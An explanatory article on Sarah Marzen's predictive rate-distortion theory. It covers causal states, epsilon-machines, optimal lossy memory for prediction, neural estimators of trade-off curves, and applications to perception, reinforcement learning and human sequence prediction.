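# Sarah Marzen's predictive rate-distortion theory: what a predictor with limited memory should keep of the past

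## What perfect prediction requires, and why memory runs out

Predictive rate-distortion theory is a branch of information theory about forecasting with limited memory. It describes how well an observer can predict a source that emits symbols one after another when the observer can keep only part of what it has seen. Sarah Marzen, a physicist at Scripps College in California, wrote her doctoral dissertation on rate-distortion theory and developed much of the predictive version with James Crutchfield of the University of California, Davis. They wanted to know what any system, living or artificial, should keep of the past when it cannot keep all of it.

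To decide what to discard, we first need to know what a perfect predictor would keep. The answer predates Marzen's work and comes from computational mechanics, an approach to structure in random sequences that goes back to the late 1980s.

### The smallest memory that loses nothing

A process is a sequence of symbols described by the probabilities of all its possible stretches. A fair coin tossed forever is one example. The theory assumes that these probabilities do not change over time.

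Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If the outcomes of X have probabilities p, then H[X] = −Σ p log₂ p. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) gives the usual interpretation of entropy as the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to identify the outcome. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a two-headed coin has an entropy of zero. The mutual information I[X; Y] is the average number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X.

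Now take two different pasts. If they give the same probabilities for every possible future, a predictor gains nothing by remembering which of them occurred. So treat them as equivalent:

past x ~ past x′ whenever P(future | x) = P(future | x′)

The groups this relation creates are the process's causal states. Shalizi and Crutchfield intend "causal" in an extremely weak sense. The entropy of the causal states is the statistical complexity, C. The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them make up the epsilon-machine.

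In an epsilon-machine, the current causal state and the next symbol together determine the next causal state. If two pasts lead to the same probabilities for all futures, including those that begin with a 1, they still lead to the same probabilities after a 1 arrives. A predictor can therefore update its state one symbol at a time without going back to earlier symbols.

No summary of the past that predicts perfectly has less entropy than the causal states. A summary can't predict better than the past itself, and causal states, by definition, predict exactly as well. Suppose another summary predicts as well as they do. It cannot group pasts from two different causal states, because the forecast for that group would blend two different distributions, and a blend has more entropy than its components have on average. So each of its groups must sit inside a single causal state (ignoring pasts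 of probability zero). The group therefore determines the causal state, and since a variable never has more entropy than another variable that determines it, the other summary has at least as much entropy as the causal states. Shalizi and Crutchfield also show that a summary that predicts as well and has no more entropy is just the causal states under other names.

The proof is about predicting the whole future. A system that needs to predict just the next symbol or two can sometimes use less memory by merging causal states that differ only in their predictions further ahead.

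The remaining quantity is the predictable information, E, which is the mutual information between the entire past and the entire future. E is only a lower bound on the memory that prediction requires. It never exceeds C, and the two are equal only when seeing the entire future would reveal which causal state it started from.

### The Even Process

*Circumventing the Curse of Dimensionality in Prediction* (Marzen and Crutchfield, 2014) uses a small example with two causal states. From state A, the process either emits 0 and stays in A or emits 1 and moves to B, each with probability 1/2. From B, it always emits 1 and returns to A. The 1s therefore come in pairs, so the number of 1s between successive 0s is always even (possibly zero). The process is in A when the number of 1s since the last 0 is even and in B when it is odd.

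The process reaches B only from A, and does so on half of its visits to A. So P(B) = P(A)/2, and since the two must sum to one, P(A) = 2/3 and P(B) = 1/3. The memory cost follows:

C = (2/3) log₂(3/2) + (1/3) log₂ 3 ≈ 0.390 + 0.528 = 0.918 bits

That is a little under one bit, because the states are not equally likely. The predictable information is also 0.918 bits, because the future reveals the state. The number of 1s before the next 0 is always odd if the process is in B and even if it is in A.

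A perfect predictor may have to store more information than it gains about the future. Swapping the labels on the two arrows out of A, so that the process stays in A on a 1 and moves to B on a 0, gives the Golden Mean Process, in which two 0s never come in a row. The state probabilities are unchanged, so a perfect predictor still stores C = 0.918 bits. But *Optimal Causal Inference* (Still, Crutchfield and Ellison, 2007) puts the predictable information, which is how much the predictor knows about what comes next, at 0.2516 bits.

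The causal state of the Golden Mean Process is its last symbol, so remembering one symbol is enough for perfect prediction. For the Even Process, no window of recent symbols is long enough to always reveal the state. If the window contains a 0, the observer can find the state by counting the 1s after it, but if it contains only 1s, the observer cannot tell whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd. A window of even length L is all 1s with probability 2^(−L/2), and states A and B then have probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, the same as with no memory. A sixteen-symbol window is all 1s with probability 1/256. The process produces 2/3 of a bit of new randomness per symbol, so storing sixteen symbols takes more than ten bits, while storing the causal state takes only 0.918 bits and is always enough for perfect prediction.

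### When there is no end of causal states

Two states take little memory to store, but Marzen and Crutchfield write that the statistical complexity is infinite for many processes, "perhaps most". The cause can be very simple.

The Simple Nonunifilar Source, another of their examples, also has two hidden states. State A always emits 1, then stays or moves to B with probability 1/2 each. State B either emits 1 and stays or emits 0 and returns to A, with probability 1/2 each. In the Even Process, someone who knew the starting state could follow the machine by reading the symbols. Here they can lose track, because A emits 1 whether the machine stays or moves to B.

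After a 0, the observer knows that the machine is in A. After n further 1s, the probability that it is in B is n/(n + 1), so the probability that the next symbol is 0 is half of that: 0, 1/4, 1/3, 3/8, 2/5 and so on. Each n gives a different forecast and is therefore a separate causal state, so the machine has infinitely many causal states even though it has only two hidden states. The memory required is still finite, about 2.7 bits, because long runs of 1s are rare.

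In this case, the observer's probabilities over the hidden states (its belief state) settle into a list of recurring values because the 0 resets the count. Without a symbol of that kind, they may never do so. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021), in *Divergent Predictive States*, give a machine with two states and two symbols for which the probabilities fall on a Cantor set, the points that remain when one removes the middle of an interval, then the middle of each remaining piece, and so on forever. The causal states are then uncountable and C is infinite. They trace the phenomenon to the mathematician David Blackwell's work in the 1950s, and hold that processes generated by finite hidden-state machines generically have infinitely many predictive states.

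All the information the past contains about the future has to pass through the machine's hidden state, and a machine with two hidden states can carry at most one bit. So a perfect predictor may need infinite memory to capture one bit or less, and most of that memory must add almost nothing to its predictions.

Marzen and Crutchfield (2017), in *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions*, worked out how fast the bill grows as the predictor approaches perfection. Let d be the amount of predictable information that a memory loses. Their construction divides the space of possible beliefs into small boxes and remembers only which box the current belief is in. Nearby beliefs give similar forecasts, so small boxes lose little. The cost in bits then grows no faster than

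(information dimension of the set of beliefs) × log₂(1/d)

where the information dimension is a fractal dimension that measures how thoroughly the beliefs fill the space. With two hidden states it cannot exceed 1, so each tenfold cut in the loss costs at most about 3.3 more bits. That sounds affordable, but the number of separate states to keep track of grows much faster. One of their examples, with three hidden states, has a box-counting dimension (the analogous measure for the number of boxes) of about 1.8, at which a tenfold cut in the loss multiplies the number of boxes by roughly 60.

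A similar law holds for windows of recent symbols, but the multiplier is the randomness per symbol divided by the rate at which a longer window improves the forecast. If old symbols stay relevant for a long time, that rate is close to zero and the multiplier can be arbitrarily large. The Even Process is one example of this problem, which can occur even in processes with only a few causal states.

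### Putting a price on memory

A predictor that has to accept some error needs to know how much memory a given amount of error saves. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had already posed this problem for communication. Let X be the thing to encode and R the memory that encodes it. A distortion d(x, r) sets the penalty for representing x by r. The rate-distortion function then gives, for each tolerated average distortion D, the lowest achievable rate:

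minimum of I[X; R] over all encodings whose average distortion is at most D

The rate is the mutual information between the past and the memory, rather than the entropy of the memory, because an encoding may be partly random. *Structure or Noise?* (Still and Crutchfield, 2007) gives an extreme case in which every past is assigned to one of c states by a uniform random draw. The memory's entropy is log₂ c bits, which grows without limit as c increases, but the memory holds no information about the past, so its rate is zero.

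Shannon's theory leaves the choice of distortion measure to the user. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, use speech as an example. A transcript has far less entropy than the sound wave and keeps all the words, but it is a poor record for identifying the speaker. They argue that choosing a distortion measure arbitrarily means deciding arbitrarily which features matter. They propose naming a second variable of interest instead, such as the words or the speaker, and defining distortion as the information about that variable that the encoding loses.

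In prediction the variable to care about is obvious. It is the future, and the information bottleneck becomes the problem of choosing a memory R of the past that maximises

I[R; future] − (1/β) I[R; past]

The first term measures how much information the memory R contains about the future, and the second is the penalty for the memory used. The trade-off parameter β sets the relative weight of the two terms, with a higher β meaning a smaller penalty on memory. Since R gets its information about the future only through the past, a bit of memory never provides more than a bit of prediction, so when β is below 1 the best policy is to remember nothing.

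For higher β, the best encoding assigns a past to memory state r with probability proportional to P(r) exp(−β × divergence). The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or relative entropy, which measures how far the forecast from r departs from the forecast that the full past would support. At moderate β, the assignment is partly random, but pasts with similar forecasts tend to share a state. As β grows, the assignment becomes less random, until each past always goes to the state whose forecast is closest to its own.

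Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, pointed out that the bottleneck and the causal states were related. Still and colleagues later proved that, for time series, the optimal memory is the set of causal states as β goes to infinity. In that limit, the memory assigns each past to a state with exactly the same forecast, and the causal states have the lowest entropy of all the summaries that do this.

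The bottleneck recovers the causal states as the weight on memory, 1/β, shrinks towards zero, but not at zero itself, so the common phrase "when memory is free" is slightly inaccurate. At zero, the second term vanishes and a complete record of the past scores as well as the causal states. At any positive weight, an equally predictive representation scores lower than the causal states by 1/β times the amount by which its entropy exceeds theirs, and this small penalty singles them out.

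Between the two extremes, the trade-off between memory and prediction follows a curve whose shape depends on the process. For the sequence 0011 repeated forever, Still and colleagues found that each bit of predictable information requires exactly one bit of memory. For a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ, they found that 70% of the full memory was enough to capture 90% of the predictable information.

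These calculations used short strings, typically three symbols of past and two of future, which distorted the results for the Even Process. The method returned three states with an entropy of about 1.48 bits, but the process has only two recurrent states, with an entropy of 0.918 bits. The extra state corresponds to the past 111, after which the number of 1s since the last 0 may be even or odd. Past and future strings this short also share only 0.292 bits, less than a third of the information that the full past and future share, so the resulting curve describes a much less predictable process than the real one. Lengthening the strings improves the results only slowly, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. Marzen and Crutchfield therefore compressed the causal states instead of the strings.

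## Why the best lossy memory is a summary of causal states

Clustering strings requires a table with one row for every possible past and one column for every possible future. If there are k symbols, pasts of length M need k^M rows and futures of length N need k^N columns. In *Predictive Rate-Distortion for Infinite-Order Markov Processes* (2016, preprint 2014), Marzen and Crutchfield took about 100,000 rows and columns as the practical limit. For a process with two symbols, that allows roughly sixteen symbols in each direction, though most studies had stopped at five.

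Five is too few even for the Even Process. Crutchfield, Ellison and Riechers (2013), in *Exact Complexity*, derived exact formulas for how the information in finite strings grows with their length. For the Even Process, when M and N are even, they reduce to a product. The share of the predictable information that the strings capture is

(1 − 2^(−M/2)) × (1 − 2^(−N/2))

Each factor is the probability that a window contains at least one 0, which reveals the state. Pasts and futures of eight symbols capture 87.9%, and those of nine capture 91.1%, so Marzen and Crutchfield's figure of eight symbols for reaching 90% is slightly low. They also say that Still and colleagues captured 27% with shorter strings, but that study's own figures give 32%.

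The problem gets much worse if the process moves from A to B on 90% of its visits to A instead of 50%. Runs of 1s then last longer, and capturing 90% of the predictable information takes pasts and futures of nearly sixty symbols. Even without the strings the process can never produce, the table would have more than a trillion rows, although the process still has only two causal states.

Strings work when a short window of the past contains most of the information needed for prediction, as it does for the Golden Mean Process. Even for the Simple Nonunifilar Source, a one-symbol window gives nearly the right trade-off curve except at very low distortion.

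### The theorem and its proof

The theorem also uses reverse-time causal states, which are defined like causal states but with past and future swapped. Two futures belong to the same reverse-time causal state if they give the same probabilities for the past. These states capture everything about the future that can be predicted from the past. The Even Process has two, one for futures with an even number of 1s before the next 0 and one for futures with an odd number.

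Marzen and Crutchfield proved that compressing the past to keep information about the future is equivalent to compressing the causal states to keep information about the reverse-time causal states. The two problems have the same trade-off curve, and an optimal memory for one gives an optimal memory for the other. Their theorem covers every level of compression, while the earlier theorem of Still and colleagues covered only the limit of infinite β.

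The first half of the proof concerns the past. Write S for the causal state. Since the past determines S, the memory's information about the past splits into two parts:

I[R; past] = I[R; S] + I[R; past | S]

The last term is the information the memory holds about the past beyond its causal state. Two pasts in the same causal state give the same forecast, so this information uses memory without improving prediction.

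Any encoding with a positive last term can be replaced by one that uses less memory and has the same average distortion. The new encoding finds the causal state of a past, then chooses a memory state at random, using the average of the probabilities that the old encoding assigned to pasts in that causal state. Each memory state still occurs with each causal state as often as before, so its forecast and the average distortion stay the same, but the last term is now zero. The best lossy memory therefore never distinguishes between pasts in the same causal state.

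For example, suppose a predictor of the Even Process stores the causal state and also the last symbol. The last symbol is always 1 in state B, but in state A it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The memory then has three equally likely states and a rate of 1.585 bits, of which 0.918 are about the causal state and 0.667 are wasted. Replacing the stored symbol in state A with a fresh coin toss brings the rate down to 0.918 bits, and the forecasts stay the same. (The memory still has three states, but two of them now make identical forecasts and can merge.)

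Two recent papers on machine learning and communication return to this point. *From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation* (2026) compares an encoder that observes the raw source with one that observes only its predictive state, when the distortion depends only on that state. By the identity above, any extra information the first encoder keeps raises its rate without lowering the distortion. *Your Probabilistic JEPA Is Secretly a Hidden Markov Model* (2026), on networks that learn by predicting representations, includes a small test with a known answer. Moderate compression removed the symbol from two steps back, which was redundant, and kept all the information about the next step. Stronger compression first reduced that information from 0.2807 to 0.2711 and eventually collapsed the memory to a single state.

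The second half of the proof concerns the future. Once the reverse-time causal state s⁻ is known, the past says nothing more about which future in that group will occur. So for any future x in the group,

P(x | past) = P(x | s⁻) × P(s⁻ | past)

and the same holds with the memory state r in place of the past. Relative entropy compares the two forecasts through their ratio, and P(x | s⁻) appears in both, so it cancels. The sum over all futures becomes a sum over reverse-time causal states. This works for any f-divergence, a family of measures built from such ratios.

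For the Even Process, the enormous table shrinks to two rows and two columns.

Marzen and Crutchfield admit that they handled infinite pasts and futures "cavalierly", since many of the probabilities in their sums are zero. A careful proof would establish the result for finite strings and then let their length grow. They expect this to work for the processes they study, in which a single long sequence is enough to determine all the probabilities, but they leave the proof to others.

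### Computing the best memory

The algorithm starts from the joint probabilities of causal states and reverse-time causal states, together with a random encoding. It then repeats three steps:

1. Reassign each causal state by the information bottleneck's formula, which favours common memory states with similar forecasts.
2. Recalculate how common each memory state is.
3. Recalculate each memory state's forecast as the average of the forecasts of the causal states now assigned to it, weighted by their share.

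Doing this for many values of β traces out the curve. The procedure can get stuck on a solution that no small change improves but that is not the best overall. Marzen and Crutchfield therefore ran 300 rounds from each of 500 random starts and kept the best result. When the curve had bumps that a true trade-off curve can't have, they used 5,000 starts and 500 rounds. They still warn that some solutions at high compression may not be optimal.

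### What survives as memory shrinks

No numerical search is necessary for the Even Process. Its causal state and reverse-time causal state determine each other, so whatever the memory knows about one it knows about the other, and the objective becomes

(1 − 1/β) I[R; S]

Below β = 1, the best policy is to store nothing, as it is for any process. Above 1, the factor is positive, so the best policy is to store both states in full, and the optimal memory jumps from 0 to 0.918 bits.

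Intermediate memories still exist. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin, and stores the causal state on heads and a blank on tails. This memory takes up 0.459 bits and predicts 0.459 bits, and no memory of that size predicts more. But varying β never singles it out, because every encoding of the causal states scores zero at β = 1, and one of the extremes scores best at any other value. So the jump means that a fixed penalty per bit never makes a partial memory the only best choice, though a predictor limited to half a bit can still use all of it.

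String clustering instead produced curved trade-offs for the Even Process, with several transitions at higher β, and overestimated the memory needed. Still and colleagues had proposed that such curvature indicates natural scales at which to simplify a process. The true trade-off is a straight line, so the Even Process has no such scales, and the apparent ones came from cutting the strings short.

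The Random Insertion Process, another of Marzen and Crutchfield's examples, does have an intermediate stage. It emits a random bit, inserts a second random bit if the first was 0, and then emits a 1 before starting again. Call its causal states A (about to emit the first bit), B (about to insert the extra bit) and C (about to emit the 1). Whether the process was in C can always be inferred from the future, so each bit of memory used for that distinction adds a full bit of prediction, and a best memory begins to store it at β = 1. The difference between A and B matters only if the next symbol is 0, because a 1 leads from either state to C. The next symbol is 0 half the time, so each bit of memory used to tell A from B adds half a bit of prediction, and a best memory leaves them merged until β reaches 2.

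In total, C costs 0.971 bits and returns all of it, while separating A from B costs another 0.551 bits and returns 0.275. Perfect prediction therefore takes 1.52 bits. (The paper's text gives 1.8 bits for this process and 1.5 for the same process run backwards, but the state probabilities show that these are the wrong way round.)

### The tent map

The last example is the tent map from chaos theory, which repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with (a/2)(1 − 2|x − 1/2|). An observer records 0 when x is below 1/2 and 1 otherwise. James, Burke and Crutchfield (2013), in *Chaos Forgets and Remembers*, worked out the epsilon-machine at a ≈ 1.769, where the recorded sequence has just four causal states.

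As β rises, the states enter the memory in the order A, B, C, D. At β = 1.9 the memory separates A from a mixture of C and D. By 3.1 it has added B, and C and D remain merged. The published transition probabilities give the following figures:

| Causal state | Share of the time | Chance that the next symbol is 1 | Uncertainty about the next symbol (bits) | Divergence of the whole forecast from the average forecast (bits) |
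|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11% | 100% | 0 | 1.24 |
| B | 11% | 32% | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| C | 29% | 73% | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| D | 49% | 57% | 0.99 | 0.03 |

If we ranked the states by how certain they make the next symbol, C would come ahead of B. Marzen and Crutchfield point out that this ranking depends only on the next symbol, while the compression depends on the whole future.

But B is already more useful than C one step ahead. An observer with no memory would give a 1 a probability of about 64%. Learning that the process is in C raises that to 73%, which hardly changes the forecast, while learning that it is in B lowers it to 32%, which reverses the best guess. For the next symbol, the divergence from the no-memory forecast is 0.30 bits for B and only 0.03 for C. Ranking states by certainty is a mistake because it gives a state credit for what the observer would have guessed anyway. The forecast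 from D, where the process spends almost half its time, is nearly the same as the no-memory forecast, so a predictor that is short of space loses very little by treating D as the default.

### When the distortion changes

The first half of the theorem holds for any distortion that compares the forecast from the full past with the forecast from the memory. The second half holds for fewer distortions. If the distortion is the squared difference between two forecasts, the common factor P(x | s⁻) no longer cancels. The causal states still simplify the calculation, but each reverse-time causal state must be weighted by the sum of the squared probabilities of its futures, so a state whose futures are concentrated on a few strings counts for more than one whose futures are spread out. For infinitely long futures these weights typically shrink to zero, and Marzen and Crutchfield suggest rescaling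 them at finite lengths and then taking the limit.

Causal states are not enough when the goal is to reproduce the output of a fixed prediction algorithm, such as an ARIMA model, a standard statistical method that extrapolates from recent values. For two pasts of the Even Process in the same causal state, the model may give different outputs because their recent symbols differ. A memory that has to match those outputs must keep that difference, even though it is useless for predicting the process. Some variable can still replace the past, but which one depends on the algorithm. Marzen and Crutchfield advise choosing an algorithm suited to the process.

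### When nobody knows the epsilon-machine

The method assumes the epsilon-machine is already known, but nobody has found one for a natural language. Hahn and Futrell (2019), in *Estimating Predictive Rate–Distortion Curves via Neural Variational Inference*, built an estimator that needs only sample sequences.

One neural network turns fifteen symbols into a noisy code, and a second predicts the next fifteen symbols from that code. A third component learns the overall distribution of codes. The code's distribution given a particular past diverges from this overall distribution, and the average divergence is an upper bound on the rate. The second network's prediction error is an upper bound on the uncertainty that remains about the future. Apart from sampling error, poor training can therefore only make a code's rate look higher than it is or make the code look less predictive than it is.

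Hahn and Futrell tested the estimator on processes with known solutions. After training on three million sequences, most runs came close to the exact curves for the Even Process and the Random Insertion Process, and clearly beat string clustering. For the Random Insertion Process, the codes formed three clusters matching the causal states A, B and C when the penalty on memory was low (1/β = 0.25). A and B merged when the penalty was high (1/β = 0.6), as the exact solution requires. Appending a symbol also moved the code between clusters, following the transitions of the epsilon-machine, even though the networks were not given the machine.

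A harder test used fifteen random symbols from a three-letter alphabet, followed by an exact copy. This process has about 14 million causal states. Networks trained on six million sequences predicted new sequences almost perfectly at almost the optimal rate, so they could encode states that were not in their training data. Networks trained on three million predicted equally well, but their estimated rate was too high.

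The estimator then gave the first curves for language, on text in English, Arabic, Russian, Chinese and Japanese. At low rates, predictive information grew roughly in proportion to memory. Further improvements required much more memory, with rates of up to 60 nats (about 87 bits), more than ten times the largest amount of predictive information. Hahn and Futrell suggest that the statistical complexity of language may be infinite.

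These curves are more reliable at low rates than at high rates. When Hahn and Futrell predicted English parts of speech, string clustering gave nearly the same results at low rates. The highest rates are upper bounds from corpora of one or two million words, and the copying test shows that the estimator can overstate the rate when it has too little data. The suggestion of infinite complexity also depends on extending a fitted curve beyond the measurements.

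### The cost of each step

Marzen and Crutchfield's preprint has a section on computational difficulty that the journal version leaves out. According to that section, inferring an epsilon-machine from data is very likely NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Calculating the joint probabilities of causal and reverse-time causal states typically takes time and storage that grow exponentially with the number of causal states, and the final compression is also NP-hard.

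With the theorem, the difficulty of the calculation depends on the number of causal states instead of the length of the strings. This makes the calculation much easier for the Even Process, but a process with infinitely many causal states has to be approximated, and nobody has bounded the effect of that approximation on the curve in general. Marzen and Crutchfield reply that clustering strings does not avoid these problems, because it assumes that the last L symbols are an adequate model of the process. When they aren't, it gives a wrong answer with no sign that anything is wrong.

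### A summary that cannot update itself

Marzen and Crutchfield note that their lossy features are "statistics and not full machines". A causal state and the next symbol determine the next causal state, but a lossy summary of causal states and the next symbol may not determine the next summary.

For example, the optimal memory for the tent map at β = 3.1 merges causal states C and D. If the next symbol is 1, both states lead to D, but if it is 0, C leads to A and D leads to C. After a 0, a predictor that has stored only "C or D" therefore can't tell whether to switch to A, the most valuable state to recognise, or stay in "C or D". To keep its summary optimal, it would have to track the full causal state separately, which would use the memory that merging was meant to save.

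The trade-off curve is a lower limit on how much a memory must hold at one moment. A device that must update its memory using only the old memory and the new symbol may need to hold more. Susanne Still's recursive information bottleneck, which compresses again at every step, addresses this problem. Marzen and Crutchfield left restating it in terms of causal states to future work.

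## How much memory an organism should spend, and tests on people and neurons

A trade-off curve gives the best performance for each amount of memory, but not how much memory an organism should use. That depends on how much its mistakes harm it and what resources it needs to avoid them. In *The evolution of lossy compression* (2017), Marzen and Simon DeDeo (Carnegie Mellon University and the Santa Fe Institute) studied how this balance shifts as the environment gets richer. Their model deals with perceiving a present state rather than forecasting, but like the predictive theory, it uses the rate-distortion function.

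The environment has N equally likely states, and the organism forms a percept of the current one. Perceiving it correctly does no harm. Mistaking state x for state y does a fixed amount of harm, d(x, y), drawn at random. Some mistakes do much more harm than others. Mistaking a tiger for a bush is worse than mistaking it for a lion, because an animal that thinks it sees a lion will still run away. The organism tolerates an average harm of D, and the question is how fast the rate must grow with N.

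The answer depends on the minimal confound, which is the pair of states that is cheapest to confuse. Its cost is d_min.

### Tolerating more than the cheapest mistake

Suppose D is greater than d_min. Then each state has some harmless synonyms, meaning states that cost less than D to confuse with it. If the costs are independent draws, there are about N × P(d < D) of them. The organism can save memory by perceiving a randomly chosen synonym instead of the true state. Before the percept arrives, its uncertainty is log₂ N bits. Afterwards, it is about log₂(N × P(d < D)) bits. The rate is the difference:

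log₂ N − log₂(N × P(d < D)) = log₂(1/P(d < D))

N cancels out. A richer environment has more states to tell apart, but the number that the organism can safely confuse grows in proportion.

For exponentially distributed costs, with D set at 1% of the average cost, about 1% of the other states are synonyms and the rate is at most 6.6 bits. This limit is equivalent to about 100 effective states (2 to the power of the rate), whether the environment has a million states or a billion. Cutting D to 0.1% raises the limit to 10 bits. The best encodings need fewer bits, because this scheme keeps the cost of every mistake below D when only the average has to be. In simulations for the preprint version, Marzen and DeDeo (2015) compressed environments with hundreds of states to a few dozen effective states at D = 1%.

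The possibility of catastrophic mistakes doesn't change this limit. Marzen and DeDeo repeated the calculation with lognormally distributed penalties, some of them enormous, and matched the share of penalties below 0.1% to the exponential case. The limit at that tolerance is the same because the organism never makes the mistakes with large penalties.

### Tolerating less

If D is below d_min, there are no harmless synonyms, because even the least serious mistake causes more distortion than the organism can tolerate on average. It therefore has to be exactly right some of the time.

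To find the least memory this takes, suppose that every mistake costs only d_min. This can only make the task easier. The average cost is then d_min times the probability of a mistake, so the organism can be wrong with probability q = D/d_min. When it is wrong, the true state could be any of the other N − 1. The rate must therefore be at least

log₂ N − H(q) − q log₂(N − 1)

where H(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. For large N, this is roughly (1 − D/d_min) log₂ N, which grows without limit.

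With N = 10,000, d_min = 1 and D = 1/2, the short formula gives half of 13.3 bits, or 100 effective states. The exact bound subtracts H(1/2), which is one bit, leaving 5.6 bits, or about 50 effective states. The short formula is therefore not a strict lower bound, although the main text of the preprint presents it as one. With N = 1,000,000, the exact bound rises to about 500 effective states. If the costs are 1 plus an exponential variable with an average of 1, an organism that tolerates D = 1.1 needs at most 3.4 bits, or about ten effective states, for either value of N.

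The true memory requirement at D = 1/2 is somewhat above the lower bound. Marzen and DeDeo's upper bound comes from an organism that picks a wrong state uniformly at random when it errs. With the same penalties for errors, this organism can be wrong a quarter of the time and needs about 570 effective states. If it instead errs only towards the quarter of wrong states with the lowest penalties, it can be wrong 44% of the time and needs about 160.

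### Why evolution might stop at the threshold

Marzen and DeDeo assume that fitness falls as the sum D + R(D)/β rises, where β is the trade-off parameter. An organism with more efficient neurons has a higher β, since each bit adds less to the sum. As evolution raises β, the best D falls.

Above d_min, this progress is safe, because new states in a large environment barely change the rate that a given D requires. Below d_min, each unit cut from D takes roughly (log₂ N)/d_min more bits, so the cut is worthwhile only if β is greater than that. High accuracy may therefore be worth the memory in a small environment but not in a large one.

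For example, suppose every mistake carries a penalty of exactly 1 and β is 15. With 10,000 states, the best organism makes a mistake 23% of the time. With a million states, it makes one 97% of the time, and its average penalty is just under d_min. In this extreme case, the organism has practically stopped perceiving because all mistakes are equally minor. If some mistakes carry larger penalties, the organism still benefits from avoiding those and gives up only the finest distinctions. Marzen and DeDeo call the result poised perception: in an environment that keeps getting richer, organisms should end up barely able to distinguish the things that are least harmful to confuse.

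The pressure is weak, though, because it depends on the logarithm of N. Going from 10,000 states to a million raises the β needed from about 13 to about 20, so neurons 50% more efficient can keep up with an environment that has a hundred times as many states. Organisms stall at the threshold only if β grows more slowly than log N. The model includes no data on whether any real environment has gained states that quickly.

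It does lead to a prediction about mimicry. Some harmless prey species avoid predators by looking like toxic ones. If predators are poised at the threshold, a mimic needs to resemble a toxic species only about as closely as two toxic species resemble each other. Mimics should therefore be less accurate where there are many equally toxic species.

### What the argument assumes

The assumption that all states are equally likely matters a great deal, because the memory requirement depends on the entropy of the environment, which equals log₂ N only under that assumption. Suppose an environment of 10,000 equally likely states gains 990,000 new ones that together make up 1% of what the organism encounters. The entropy rises by 0.15 bits, instead of the 6.6 bits it would rise if all million states were equally likely. An organism could then perceive everything perfectly with almost the same memory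 as before, and would face little pressure to return to the threshold.

The threshold also requires d_min to stay fixed as N grows. With plain exponential penalties, d_min shrinks because larger environments contain mistakes with ever smaller penalties. Any tolerance above zero eventually exceeds the smallest penalty, and the high-accuracy regime disappears. Marzen and DeDeo get a fixed threshold by adding a minimum penalty to every mistake. This is reasonable if every misperception does some harm, but it is an assumption about the environment.

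The number of harmless synonyms must also grow in proportion to N. It does so even when distortions are partly correlated, provided that the correlations spread more slowly than the environment grows. Simulations with pairwise correlations gave the same two regimes. The number of synonyms doesn't grow this way when the environment grows by covering a wider range. If the state is a normally distributed number with variance σ² and the distortion is the squared error, the rate is ½ log₂(σ²/D) for any tolerance D below σ². Doubling σ adds one bit at every such D, because the new values are too far from the old ones to be synonyms for them. This case therefore has no regime in which memory stops growing.

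The assumption that memory's cost is linear matters less. Marzen and DeDeo say that their results hold for other costs that rise with the rate, and the push towards the threshold remains if the cost is proportional to the number of effective states. A cost that levels off could remove that push, since extra bits would then add almost nothing to the cost. The model leaves out the cost of computing the percept.

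### When the organism can act

The organism in this model only perceives, and the predictor in the earlier theorem only watches. Marzen (2024), in *Resource-rational reinforcement learning and sensorimotor causal states, and resource-rational maximiners*, which she revised in 2025, combines the two with action. A hidden world state w produces partial observations. The organism turns its history h of observations and actions into a sensory state s, and chooses an action a using only s. The action earns a reward and influences the next world state. The organism maximises

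total reward − μ I[s; a] − λ I[h; s]

where λ is the price of a bit of sensory memory and μ is the price of a bit passed on to the muscles.

Susanne Still had earlier proposed an objective that replaced reward with information about future observations. Marzen objects that an organism whose memory takes few resources would then steer into long repetitive loops, because a loop's past is highly informative about its future. Rewards such as food give the organism a reason to do something else.

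Marzen proves that an optimal sensor keeps only information about the history's sensorimotor causal state σ. Two histories belong to the same sensorimotor causal state if they give the same probabilities for the current world state, so these states are the organism's possible belief states.

The proof follows the causal-state compression theorem, with σ in place of the causal state. If a sensor distinguishes between histories in the same group, a sensor that averages over the group uses less memory without changing the reward or the information passed to the muscles. The reward stays the same even though the organism's actions affect what it sees later, because the new organism takes each action as often as the old one did in each belief state, and the next belief depends only on the current belief, the action and the next observation.

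Marzen adds that as λ goes to zero, the best sensor stores the sensorimotor causal states in full. This also requires that every difference between those states affects the reward. If the reward were always the same, the best sensor would store nothing at any positive λ.

Calculating the best possible reward for each pair of rates is still hard. There are usually uncountably many belief states, so Marzen's general algorithm becomes impractical even for simple environments. Her worked example avoids this problem by using a linear system with Gaussian noise. She also doubts that the objective fits every organism. Bacteria seem to use the strategy that does best in the worst environment they might face, instead of the one with the highest expected reward.

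### How people predict

An experiment can compare an organism's performance with the best possible at its rate. Ferdinand, Yu and Marzen did this with people in their 2024 preprint, *Humans are resource-rational predictors in a sequence learning task*. Participants predicted sequences generated by machines with hidden states and received feedback as they went through clicker training, a technique from animal training. For each machine, the researchers computed the highest accuracy achievable at each rate. They measured a participant's rate as the mutual information between that person's predictions and the causal state of the sequence.

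Efficiency in this sense is different from accuracy. Take a sequence of 0s and 1s in which each symbol repeats the last one 90% of the time, so that the causal state is the last symbol. Three people might predict it as follows:

| Strategy | Accuracy | Rate (bits) | Best possible at that rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess a repeat | 90% | 1 | Yes |
| Guess a repeat three times in four | 70% | 0.19 | Yes |
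| Guess 0 after a 0, toss a coin after a 1 | 70% | 0.31 | No |

The second person is as efficient as the first, despite being wrong three times as often. The third is as accurate as the second but uses more information.

Most participants resembled the second person. Their rates varied, and they came close to the best accuracy possible at their own rate, but their accuracy was well below the maximum. Participants whose predictions contained more information about the causal state also did significantly better on a complex digit span test, a standard measure of working memory.

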